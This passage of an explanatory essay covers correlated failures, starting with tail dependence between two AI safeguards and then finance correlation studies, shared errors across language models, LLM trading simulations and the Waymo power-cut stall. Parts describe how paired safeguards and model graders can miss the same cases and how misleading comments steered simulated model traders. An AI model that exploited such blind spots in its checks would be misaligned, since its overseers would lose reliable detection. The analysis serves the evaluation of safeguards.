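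Nor can anyone read the coefficient off an overall measure of agreement. Müller compares copulas that have the same value of Kendall's τ. To find τ, pick two requests at random. It is the chance that both safeguards rank them in the same order, minus the chance that they rank them in opposite orders. A Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.8 has a τ of 0.59, and so do the others in this table:

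| Copula | Lower tail dependence | Upper tail dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, correlation 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Student t, correlation 0.8, ν = 4 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Clayton, θ = 2.88 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Gumbel, θ = 2.44 | 0 | 0.67 |

The parameter θ sets the strength of dependence in the last two copulas. Under the Gumbel copula, the safeguards would agree closely about the most blatant requests, but their joint misses would dwindle. Under the Clayton copula, their joint misses would persist and their close agreement about the most blatant requests would fade, which is much worse for anyone relying on them. In all four cases, the safeguards rank a random pair of requests in the same order about 80% of the time.

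### Too few extremes

Choosing between these copulas requires extreme cases, which are always scarce. If a team tests both safeguards on 1,000 dangerous requests and the safeguards are independent, it will almost certainly find at most one joint miss. But that would also happen about 63% of the time under the Gaussian copula above, and 22% of the time under the t copula. Finding at most one joint miss in a test of this size therefore does little to rule out a joint miss rate 13 times the rate under independence.

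Extreme value theory tries to get more out of the data by using moderately extreme cases to estimate very extreme ones. Testers can apply the same idea to a model's rare misbehaviour. A threshold method keeps only the observations beyond some level θ and studies how far beyond it they go. For a wide class of distributions, the observations above a high threshold approximately follow a single family, the generalized Pareto distribution:

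G(x) = 1 − (1 + ξ(x − θ)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ measures how spread out the excesses are, and ξ describes the shape of the tail. A positive ξ means a heavy, power-law tail, zero means a light tail like that of a normal distribution, and a negative ξ means there is a largest possible value. The method is attractive because it requires only these few numbers, not the full distribution.

The threshold has to be high enough for the approximation to hold but low enough to leave some data. Longin and Solnik (2000), in *Extreme Correlation of International Equity Markets*, set thresholds for 456 monthly returns from each of five stock markets, covering 1959 to 1996. They simulated data with known tails and based the thresholds on the number of observations that gave the smallest average error. For falls in share prices, this left 25 months for the United States, 18 for France and 16 each for the United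 Kingdom, Germany and Japan.

So 38 years of data yielded only about two dozen useful months. For the US falls, the estimate of ξ was 0.18 with a standard error of 0.22, which is compatible with a heavy tail, a light tail or a tail with an end point. Even a long and careful record was not enough to tell which kind of tail the falls have, and the danger of optimising a measure depends largely on which kind its errors have.

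Tail dependence is also hard to estimate because the coefficient describes cases more extreme than any in the data. Frahm and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets from a distribution whose coefficient is zero and estimated it with six methods. Even with 5,000 observations in each dataset, the average estimates ranged from 0.12 to 0.36. For the method with the highest average, increasing the observations from 250 to 5,000 cut the standard error from 0.044 to 0.010 but barely changed the average, so the extra data did little to correct the bias.

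The same methods did much better when tail dependence was present. With a true coefficient of 0.44 and 5,000 observations, the estimates from five of the six methods averaged within 0.02 of it, and the sixth gave 0.57. An estimate near 0.3 could therefore mean a true coefficient of 0.3 or no tail dependence. Frahm and colleagues advise testing first whether tail dependence exists, and using several methods on the same data. They also warn against assuming that each variable is normal when it isn't, which in one of their examples made strong tail dependence almost disappear from the plot.

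For two safeguards, it may be more useful to estimate how often both miss at their actual miss rates than to estimate the limit. This takes thousands of test cases, but unlike the limit, it can be estimated directly from the data.

### The same correlation, measured on different days

A natural way to look for correlation breakdown is to split the data into quiet and volatile days and compare their correlations. Boyer, Gibson and Loretan (1997) showed in *Pitfalls in Tests for Changes in Correlations* that this method will usually find a breakdown even when there isn't one.

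Across all adults, height and shoe size are correlated. Among people between 175 and 176 centimetres tall, height is almost useless for predicting shoe size, because their heights barely differ and the differences in shoe size come from other things. In a group made up of jockeys and basketball players, height predicts shoe size very well. The relation between height and shoe size is the same in each group, and only the spread of heights differs.

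The theorem puts this exactly. Let x and y be jointly normal with correlation ρ, and select only the cases in which x falls in some set A. The correlation among them, known as a conditional correlation, is

ρ(A) = ρ / √(ρ² + (1 − ρ²) × Var(x) / Var(x | A))

where Var(x | A) is the variance of x among the selected cases. To prove it, write y as a multiple of x plus independent noise. Selecting on x changes neither the multiple nor the noise. It changes only how much x varies, and so how much of the variation in y comes from x. If R is the variance of x among the selected cases divided by its overall variance, the result can also be written as

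ρ(A)² / (1 − ρ(A)²) = R × ρ² / (1 − ρ²)

Each side is the part of y's variance that x explains, divided by the part it doesn't. Selection simply multiplies this ratio by R.

With a constant correlation of 0.5, the formula gives these results:

| Cases selected by x | R | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 0.500 |
| Most extreme 10%, both ends together | 4.39 | 0.771 |
| The remaining 90% | 0.62 | 0.415 |
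| Top 10% only | 0.169 | 0.231 |
| The tenth just above the middle | 0.005 | 0.042 |

The relation in these data never changed, but an analyst who compared the correlation of 0.771 on wild days with 0.415 on quiet ones might well announce a breakdown. Another analyst might take only the top 10% of the same data and find that the correlation had more than halved.

Selecting cases from both ends of x raises the measured correlation, because the group contains very high and very low values and x varies a lot. Selecting from only the high end lowers it, because every x is high and the remaining differences are small. Selecting on both variables can lower it further. Longin and Solnik calculate that if two normal variables have a correlation of 0.8, the correlation is 0.48 among cases where both are more than one standard deviation above average, 0.24 at three standard deviations and 0.14 at four.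 It approaches zero as the threshold rises, consistent with the Gaussian copula's tail coefficient of zero.

This also explains part of the earlier account of optimisation. When selection kept only the top 10% of candidates, the correlation between a normal measure and the goal fell from 0.90 overall to 0.65 among those left, which is exactly the figure the theorem gives. The correlation fell only because the range of scores had narrowed, and the measure was as accurate as before.

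Boyer and colleagues applied their theorem to daily changes in the German mark and the Japanese yen against the dollar from 1991 to 1998. The overall correlation was 0.504. It was 0.726 on the most extreme 10% of days for the mark and 0.386 on the rest, and both figures were within the range that a constant correlation would produce. They mention other evidence that correlations change, but argue that splitting the data by its own values can't show this. They recommend starting with a model that allows for a change, such as one with separate quiet and hectic regimes, and then testing whether the estimated correlations differ.

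### How much of a real crisis can this explain?

In the first half of 1998, before Russia's default, the average correlation between changes in 26 yield spreads (gaps between interest rates) across 10 economies was 0.11. It was 0.37 from mid-August to mid-September and 0.12 after mid-October. Loretan and English cite these figures in *Evaluating "correlation breakdowns" during periods of market volatility* and ask how much of such changes higher volatility alone could explain.

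As a rough check, the theorem implies that one typical pair's correlation could rise from 0.11 to 0.37 without any change in the relation only if R were about 13, meaning daily swings about 3.6 times their usual size. That is large but conceivable in such a month.

Loretan and English ran their test on daily returns from the 1990s, not on those spreads. They calculated the correlation within each quarter for three pairs: British and German shares, British and German government bonds, and the dollar's rates against the mark and the yen. Even if the data aren't normal, the theorem holds for a straight-line relation with independent noise, and the three pairs were reasonably close to that. For shares, the correlations in only 3 of 34 quarters fell outside the range that a constant relation would produce 90% of the time, about as many as expected by chance. The high correlation between British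 and German shares in late 1998 was roughly what the theorem predicted from the size of the price swings.

The theorem fitted the currencies less well. In some quarters during and after the Mexican crisis that began in December 1994, their correlations were much higher than it predicted. Loretan and English think the relation may really have changed for a time, perhaps because central banks were intervening together.

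An apparent breakdown can still cost people money. An investor who estimates a correlation only from quiet days gets 0.415 when the true figure is 0.5, and so believes a portfolio is better diversified than it is. Loretan and English point out that risk managers sometimes rely on a short run of recent data, about a year's worth at one major bank, so a calm spell could mislead them. They also warn against stress tests that assume larger price swings but keep the correlations from quiet markets. Given the theorem, risk managers may not need a new theory of crises, but they do need to use correlations that match the volatility they assume.

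### Falling markets and rising markets

Longin and Solnik avoided the selection problem by comparing the real figures to those that normally distributed data with a constant correlation would produce. They paired the US market with each of the other four and looked at large falls and large rises separately.

Their measure of dependence is 1 − α², where α is a parameter of the model they fitted to the extremes. It is 0 if extreme returns are independent and 1 if they always go together. For the United States and the United Kingdom it came out as follows:

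| Monthly move beyond | Falls | Rises | Expected if normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| 5% | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| 8% | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

As the threshold gets higher, the estimates for rises decrease, much as they would in normally distributed data, but the estimates for falls do not. At the thresholds that Longin and Solnik considered best, dependence averaged 0.505 for falls and 0.124 for rises across the four pairs, and the difference was statistically significant in three of them.

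For the US and UK, the figures at those thresholds were 0.578 when prices were falling and 0.226 when they were rising, which correspond to tail-dependence coefficients of about 0.43 and 0.16. Under the fitted model, when one market has an extreme month, the other does too about 43% of the time if prices are falling and about 16% of the time if they are rising.

This pattern is better evidence of a real change than a simple comparison of calm and volatile days. Volatility alone can't explain it, because big rises are volatile too. Simulations in which volatility varied but the correlation stayed constant also failed to reproduce it, because the simulated correlation went to zero in the extremes. The result also didn't depend only on the crash of October 1987, because the British market had 19 monthly falls of more than 10%.

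But the last row of the table is based on only about seven such months in the United States. Even at the preferred thresholds, the estimate of 0.578 had a standard error of 0.121, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.34 to 0.82, and the size of the difference is much less certain than its direction.

A Gaussian or t copula couldn't represent this asymmetry, because each treats joint highs and joint lows alike. *Dependence Structure and Extreme Comovements in International Equity and Bond Markets* describes a model that switches between a normal regime with symmetric dependence and another with asymmetric dependence. Boyer and colleagues had recommended a similar approach. In the model, assets of the same type in different countries depended strongly on each other in both regimes, and most of all in the asymmetric one. Shares and bonds were only weakly dependent, even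 within one country, though this finding predates the change in their relation since 2020.

### The dispute over Hong Kong

In October 1997 the Hong Kong stock market crashed, and share prices fell around the world. Economists call it contagion when a shock in one market strengthens its links with others. They had usually tested for it by checking whether correlations rose after the shock.

Forbes and Rigobon (1999), in *No Contagion, Only Interdependence*, argued that this test was biased, because markets swing more after a shock and larger swings raise the correlation by themselves. They proposed a correction. If ρ* is the correlation measured in the crisis and δ is the proportional increase in the variance of the market where the shock began, the corrected correlation is

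ρ = ρ* / √(1 + δ(1 − ρ*²))

This formula inverts the theorem of Boyer, Gibson and Loretan. If the measured correlation is 0.771 and the variance is 4.39 times its usual level, then δ, the proportional increase in variance, is 3.39 and the formula gives an adjusted correlation of 0.5.

They compared Hong Kong's links with 27 other markets in the month after the crash and over a longer period. Without the correction, the average correlation rose from 0.20 in the stable period to 0.53 in the month of turmoil, and the rise counted as contagion in 15 countries. With it, the averages were 0.22 and 0.32, and only Italy's rise still counted as contagion. Belgium's correlation with Hong Kong went from 0.14 to 0.71 without the correction and from 0.15 to 0.37 with it.

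The paper's title is stronger than these figures support. The corrected average still rose, and each country's figure was very uncertain because one month contains only about 20 trading days. Belgium's corrected figure of 0.37, for example, had a standard error of 0.25. A test this weak would miss many real increases, so failing to find contagion in 26 countries doesn't show that there was none.

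The correction also assumes that every shock to Hong Kong's prices passes to other markets in the same proportion. Corsetti, Pericoli and Sbracia, in *Some Contagion, some Interdependence*, object that some shocks are specific to Hong Kong. When they allowed for a plausible level of such shocks, they found contagion in at least 5 of 17 countries, whereas existing tests had found it in at most one.

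A simple case shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose two markets share a common influence with variance 1, and each also has its own independent influence with variance 1. Their correlation is 0.5. If only the variance of the first market's own influence changes, rising to 4, the correlation should fall to 0.32, because most of the new movement has nothing to do with the other market. But under Forbes and Rigobon's formula, the first market's total variance has risen 2.5 times, so the correlation should rise to 0.67. If the measured correlation is still 0.5, the formula adjusts it down to 0.34 and the test finds no contagion, even though the link between the markets has strengthened enough to keep the correlation above 0.32.

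Forbes and Rigobon acknowledged that their formula assumed no common shocks and no feedback between markets, but believed that relaxing these assumptions made little difference. Rigobon later became more doubtful about all such methods. In his review *Contagion, spillover and interdependence* (2016), he argues that correlations, ordinary regressions and most of the other usual tools are biased when markets influence each other or respond to something unobserved. This bias changes with volatility, so it can look exactly like a change in the relation between markets. He concludes that no single technique solves the problem.

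Part of the disagreement is about how to define contagion. Rigobon admits that his own definition has changed over the years, and that he found evidence of contagion under every definition. Forbes (2012), in *The "Big C"*, also moved to a definition based on spillovers from extreme negative shocks. For somebody deciding how much to borrow, the label matters less than whether the ordinary relation already implied the joint losses. If it did, a better model of that relation could have predicted them, whereas no amount of data from the old regime would have been enough if the relation had changed.

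### Comparing easy and hard test cases

Developers of AI systems can make the same mistake as the analyst with the wild and quiet days. Suppose a team uses an automatic grader to score a model's answers, and experts score a sample of the same answers. The two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5 over the whole sample. To check whether the grader can still be trusted on hard questions, the team takes the 10% of answers with the lowest automatic scores and finds a correlation of 0.23.

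The theorem predicts this result for a grader that is equally accurate everywhere, because the answers in the bottom tenth all have similar scores. The result therefore does not show that the grader fails when it matters most. If the team had checked the clearest passes and the clearest failures together, it would have found a correlation of about 0.77 and might have trusted the grader too much.

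The same thing can happen when someone else has labelled the questions easy or hard in advance. If automatic scores on the hard questions have a third of the variance they have overall, R is 1/3, and a correlation of 0.5 should drop to about 0.32. The team should therefore compare the correlation on the hard questions with 0.32. A measured correlation of 0.05 would be cause for concern, but 0.30 would not. With only 100 hard questions, chance alone could move the result by almost 0.2 in either direction, so 0.20 would be weak evidence either way.

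A simpler check is to fit a line that predicts the experts' marks from the grader's scores, then compare its slope and the scatter around it on the hard questions with those on the rest. Selecting answers by the grader's scores changes the correlation but not the slope or the scatter, at least when the relation is linear with constant noise. If the slope is flatter or the scatter wider on the hard questions, the grader really does work differently there. The check fails if the team selects the hard cases by the experts' marks, because that changes the line too.

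## Do policies built on the same models fail together?

Two safeguards that miss the same requests give less protection than one would expect from their separate miss rates. The same problem affects larger groups, such as a hundred investors who all take advice from AI models. Many of the models' mistakes cancel out if they are different, but adding more investors or more models barely helps if the models all make the same mistakes.

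### The variance floor

Suppose N policies estimate the same quantity. The error of each has variance σ², and the average correlation between the errors of any two is ρ. The variance of the group's mean error is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

Var(mean error) = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / N

As the group grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first stays the same. If ρ is positive, the variance of the mean error therefore can't fall below ρσ².

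The effective number is how many independent policies would give the same variance as the whole group:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

It never exceeds 1/ρ, so even a modest correlation sets a low ceiling:

| Average correlation | 3 policies | 10 policies | 100 policies | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
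| 0.96 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

The formula covers only the part of the error that varies from case to case. If every model overrates every share by 5%, their average does too, whatever the value of ρ. Because ρ is an average over all cases, it is also a poor measure of tail dependence, so errors with a low correlation may still coincide on the worst days.

### The same wrong answers

Language models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict, although developers often assume that models from rival companies make different ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers in two large sets of multiple-choice results. In one, 71 models answered about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked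 among the wrong answers at random. In the other set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, pairs that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

Models can pick the same wrong answer more often than chance predicts even if they share no training data, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two students from different schools would do the same on a trick question. But shared errors make a second model less useful for checking the first, whether they come from shared training data or a misleading question.

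In the larger set, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for pairs of models from the same company and about 8 points higher for pairs that shared a base architecture. These effects are too small to explain the gap between 42% and 13%. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. Faulty answer keys could account for part of this, because two models that both gave the true answer would be counted as making the same error if the key was wrong.

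Shared errors also mislead anyone who uses one model to grade another. The grader marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer. In these data, graders therefore overrated models that were less accurate than they were, especially models from the same company.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead ranked real CVs with a language model picked at random from 20, about 20% got none, as many as if there were only five or six independent firms. Every firm was filling the same job, and some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for it. Good judges would agree on them too, so the 20% doesn't measure shared error alone.

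Voting doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weak models can also lower a vote's accuracy, so the comparison with the best model exaggerates the harm from correlation. Still, if 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 98% of the time. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote couldn't identify which one.

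### Trading on sound and misleading information

In a market, shared errors can also move the prices that everyone else relies on. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) studies this with language models as traders. Co-author Andrew Lo had earlier reconstructed the quantitative funds' losses of 2007.

In one study, researchers gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and the analysts' opinions. They fitted a line predicting each model's trades from the price gap, then compared what the lines left unexplained. This remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and would have a variance of 0.010 for the average of an unlimited number of models. The correlation between the models' remainders is therefore about 0.48, and the effective number of independent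 models can't exceed about two.

The correlation was higher between more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. But seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so one unusual model could shift much of the result. The unexplained part of a trade also isn't necessarily an error. If all the models reacted sensibly to the price trend, that would raise the correlation too. The link with capability is more believable because Kim and colleagues found a similar one with far more models and a different method.

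Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one share, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Copies of one language model traded alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. For each of three models, replacing more of the noise traders with copies of the model reduced the tracking error, which is the average distance between the price and the true value. The models were given a fair-value estimate and traded towards it, so their agreement helped.

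The result reversed when the shared information was misleading. In every round, each model received eight comments claiming that the fair-value estimate was 25% to 30% too high and telling it to trade on a lower one. When language models made up the whole market, the tracking error rose to between five and seven times its level with noise traders alone. Every order had pushed the price towards the true value when the comments were neutral, but with misleading comments only 68% of orders from Gemini 2.0 Flash did so, 54% from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

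These figures are better evidence of how much damage a shared false belief can do than of how easily one would arise. The researchers gave every trader the same false comments and told it to act on them, so the errors were correlated by design. Each market also contained only one kind of language model. A mixed market might have done better, but not if all the models treated the comments as true. The simulations tested only three models, which is too few to establish that greater capability makes such a market less stable.

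### A live record of three models

In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) collected real daily buy or sell calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, most of them in technology, from February to November 2026. All three models gave a call on the same stock and date 189 times. In calm markets, 97.0% of these shared calls were unanimous Buys. When the Nasdaq-100 index was lower than about a month earlier, the share was 95.6%, a difference of about one call.

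A call counted as correct if the price had moved the right way about a month later. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.96, which gives an effective number of

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.96) = 1.03

Each of the three models was right about 60.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right 64.9% of the time. The actual majority was right 59.9% of the time, so asking three models was no better than asking one.

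The models already agreed almost completely before prices fell, so their agreement could hardly increase under stress. Someone watching for a correlation breakdown would have seen no change. The models could have been wrong together at any time, but the cost depended on what the market did next.

A correlation this high doesn't require the models to reason alike. When two models disagree about whether to buy or sell, one is right and the other wrong. If both have accuracy p, they disagree on a share

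2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

of their calls. With p = 0.6 and ρ = 0.96, that is about one call in 50. Three advisers who said "Buy" every day without reading anything would have an error correlation of exactly 1. The figure of 0.96 therefore mostly restates how often all three models said "Buy", and a common habit of optimism would be enough to produce it.

The shared calls also overstate how much the models agreed overall. Holds don't count as calls, so the sample leaves out every case in which one model recommended holding while another recommended buying or selling. DeepSeek gave 205 Sells over the whole period, but almost none came on a date when both other models also gave a call on that stock. Its share of Sells rose from 18% in calm markets to 32% after a market fall, while Claude's rose only from about zero to 2%. An investor who treated "hold" as a warning would have found more disagreement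 than an effective number of 1.03 suggests.

The evidence comes from one author, who built the trading system and chose the stocks, and it includes only one major sell-off, in October and November 2026. The accuracy figures leave out much of that sell-off because the outcomes of the latest calls weren't yet known. Most of the falls in the sample were mild, and buying after them was usually profitable. The record is good evidence that three leading models can lean the same way for months, but it includes too little market stress to measure what that costs in a crash.

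### Selling by the same rules

Even if every AI adviser had the same opinion about shares, the market would crash only if people or programs sold. To separate the effect of shared opinions from that of automatic selling, *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulated AI advisers that manage money for many clients.

Each simulated adviser depends on one of a few model providers and has opinions about 20 stocks. Part of each opinion is common to all providers, part is specific to one provider and part is personal to the client. For a very large number of clients, the effective number of independent opinions is

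1 / [(1 − h)(c + (1 − c)H)]

where h is the personal share of the variation in opinions, and c is the share of the rest that all providers have in common. H measures how concentrated the market is, as the sum of the providers' squared market shares. One provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, which makes H about 0.66. With h = 0.4 and c = 0.48, the effective number is 2.0. Splitting the market among endlessly many providers would raise it only to 3.5, because they would still have part of their opinions in common.

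The value of c comes from the experiment by Ross and colleagues, so the effective number of 2.0 isn't independent support for their result. The personal share of 0.4 is an assumption.

The advisers also follow automatic rules. Half of them sell when volatility rises above a target, and 30% cut a client's holdings in half after a loss of 15%. Selling lowers prices, which raises volatility and deepens losses, and this can trigger more selling. Portfolio insurance worked in much the same way in 1987.

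Kohli measured tail selling as the five-day market drop, caused by the advisers' own trades, that is exceeded only 1% of the time. With advisers managing 5% of the market, this drop was about 1.4%, and it didn't grow when opinions became more concentrated. An adviser who prefers one stock usually buys it by selling another, which has little effect on the market as a whole, while the automatic rules sell everything at once.

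The remedies that worked therefore changed the rules. The ranges here are 95% confidence intervals:

| Change to the simulated market | Effect on tail selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% (±5) |
| More personal opinions (h = 0.8) | +6% (±3) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) |
| A cap on the advisers' trading after heavy trading | −35% (±4) |
| Different rule settings for different clients | −52% (±6) |
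| The last three together | −63% (±4) |

The cap restricted trading on about 15% of days when used alone, but on only 0.7% when combined with the other two measures, because the advisers then rarely traded heavily enough to trigger it. The combination had no measurable cost to clients. It also reduced tail selling by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative assumptions, including different effects of trades on prices.

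The best remedy depended on the rule. When every adviser had a volatility target, varying the settings cut tail selling by 65% and spreading out trades cut it by 19%. All the advisers saw the same rise in volatility, so spreading out trades couldn't stop them from reacting together. When every adviser sold after losses, spreading out trades cut tail selling by 34%, while varying the settings had no clear effect. Clients held different amounts in shares, so they already reached the loss limit at different times.

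But the simulation could hardly have shown that more providers help, because its selling rules don't depend on the provider. In practice, a provider's model might also choose when to sell, so using several providers could vary the selling rules too. The simulated advisers are also simple programs, not language models, and other investors respond to their trades only through a price formula.

Provider diversity did help when a single provider failed. Kohli gave one provider's advisers a falsely pessimistic view for five days. The market fell by up to 1.05% when that provider served 80% of clients, but by only 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When all providers received the false view, the market fell by about 1.2% or 1.3%, whether or not it was concentrated. So even in this simulation, a shared opinion about the whole market can cause a market-wide fall. This fits the results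 with misleading comments, where a second provider would not have helped if the comments had misled its model too.

Kohli also recommends using diverse models to reduce crowding in individual stocks, but the results only partly support this. Making opinions more personal reduced price distortions between stocks by 10% to 15%. Having ten equal providers reduced them by only about 5% when advisers acted strongly on their opinions, and had no clear effect otherwise.

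When Kohli replayed real share prices with AI advisers managing 10% of the market, the advisers deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points. With the three measures in place, this fell to about 2.5 points, though that figure is very uncertain. The advisers' automatic selling was most dangerous in a fast crash. In the longer decline of 2008, they sold early and bought back before the bottom, which raised the lowest point slightly.

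### Language models that herd less than people

Some experiments suggest that AI could make markets calmer. In the Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated an experiment first run on 32 finance professionals, this time using four language models as the participants. Participants trade an asset of unknown value. Each gets a private clue about the value and can see what earlier participants did. Herding means ignoring your own clue and following the others.

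The language models based their decisions on their own clues 61% to 97% of the time, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Earlier trades led the models to ignore their clues in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people. When this happened, the models usually traded against the trend. Even after Hansen and Lee explained when following the trend would be profitable, the models still tended not to follow it.

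This doesn't contradict the findings of correlated errors, because models can make the same mistake without copying one another, just as students who revise from the same misprinted textbook will give the same wrong answer. Each participant in the experiment had a private clue, so a model that relied on its own information would often act differently from the others. In Zhang's record, the models judged the same well-known companies and could agree without copying anyone. Hansen and Lee explicitly leave aside the risk that many investors will use similar models.

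Their experiment illustrates that risk. The clues were colours, and the models did well when green meant the value was probably high and red meant it was probably low. When the researchers swapped the meanings, the models made very few rational decisions, even though the instructions explained the colours. The models had come to rely on the usual meanings of red and green, so they could all fail when those meanings changed, even if they never copied one another.

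*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language models kept prices close to an asset's true value in a setting where people often create bubbles. But the models ended with more similar amounts of money than people did, which suggests that their strategies varied less. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found that behaviour varied widely between models in a market with six traders, and suggests that the stable prices in earlier experiments may have come from testing too few kinds of model.

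The type of AI also matters. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw money from a fund. Programs that learned by trial and reward coordinated well but withdrew too much when there was a risk of default, which made the fund more fragile. Language models had differing expectations, so they coordinated less well and were harder to predict.

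Language models may also follow an expert more readily than a crowd. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the Federal Reserve experiment with *Fin-Bias*, a test in which models largely copied the analyst rating in a report, even when the rating was fake. If many models read the same report, they could all make the same trade without observing each other. Ren and colleagues conclude that nobody has tested which behaviour dominates in live markets.

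### When success depends on being different

In the Minority Game, players simultaneously choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) used this game in *Crowded at the Frontier* to test whether a better model keeps its advantage when more players use that model. They mixed Gemini 3.1 Pro, the stronger model, with the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in groups of 11. Each player could see which side had won each of the last three rounds.

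Suppose players with the weaker model choose a particular side with probability ½ + ε, and those with the stronger model choose the opposite side with probability q. If a share f of the players have the stronger model, the average lead of the first side is

2ε(1 − f) − (2q − 1)f

While this is positive, the stronger model's side is less crowded and tends to win. The advantage disappears when the expression reaches zero, at

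f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1)

Above that share, the players with the stronger model become the crowd. Chong and colleagues estimated ε as 0.039 and q as 0.737 from separate games, which gives an f* of 0.14, or between one and two of the 11 players.

A win was worth 1 point and a loss −1. A single player with the stronger model did better than the others by 0.11 points a round, though this could easily be chance. With two or three such players, the advantage was gone. It vanished at a share of about 0.13 of the players, close to the prediction. With six, a share of 0.55, they did worse than the others by 0.33 points a round. The correlation between their choices was only 0.22 to 0.25, but that was enough to put them on the crowded side too often.

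In another test, every player received a private random number, which the players could use to choose different sides. The correlation fell in two of the three settings, but the stronger model did not regain its advantage. The players' choices followed the number only slightly more often than they would have by chance. Random choices would also have removed the single strong player's advantage, which comes only from being predictable in a way the others are not.

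This was a small pilot with one pair of models and at most three runs per setting. A group of six is a majority of 11, so it would lose whenever all its members agreed, whatever their reasons. The reversal therefore doesn't depend on the stronger model having worked out what the others would do. Any shared rule could produce it, and a more reliable model would lose more by following that rule more consistently.

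## What have real emergencies and record extremes shown about systems in use?

Most of the evidence so far comes from researchers deliberately breaking a correlation or from market crises, in which people decided how much to trust a model. Driverless taxis, hospital alerts and weather forecasts offer evidence from outside finance.

### Driverless taxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Many traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road.

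Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car asks a remote operator to confirm that it can go and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks early on out of caution, and they had worked in smaller outages. But the checks work only if the cars need help at different times.

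According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's regulator, the first lights failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars stood waiting at dark junctions, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

According to the company, the requests did arrive together. A made-up example shows why that matters. Suppose 800 cars each need one minute of an operator's time after every 40 minutes of driving. About 20 operators are busy at any moment, and 35 are nearly always enough. If a power cut makes each car need help after every 10 minutes instead, 35 operators can still answer only 35 requests a minute. Each car then gets an answer once every 23 minutes and spends about 12 of them waiting. A bigger fleet needs fewer operators per car on ordinary days, because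 random peaks partly cancel out, but the peak in a power cut grows in proportion to the fleet.

Waymo's filing doesn't give the number of requests or explain why the trouble began five hours after the first lights failed. The outage may have spread, or traffic may have got worse. The sun also sets at about 5 pm in late December, and darkness could make an unlit junction harder to judge.

The cars may instead have lost contact with their operators. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights, and a car that can't reach an operator also has to wait. Waymo blames the backlog. In both explanations, one event affected many cars at once, but hiring more operators would help only with the backlog.

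### Counting the stalled cars

Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of the stops, the car resumed driving by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the number caused by waiting for confirmation is unknown. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 traffic signals that were out that day.

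Some reports gave the number of stops as the number of stalled cars. San Francisco's transportation authority (SFCTA) wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gave a similar figure, but Waymo had only a little over half that many cars in the area.

The harm to emergency services is clearer. According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire. KTVU reported in *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* that the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and that one call spent 53 minutes on hold. The hotline was supposed to help when a car got stuck, but the surge that held up the cars also delayed answers on the hotline.

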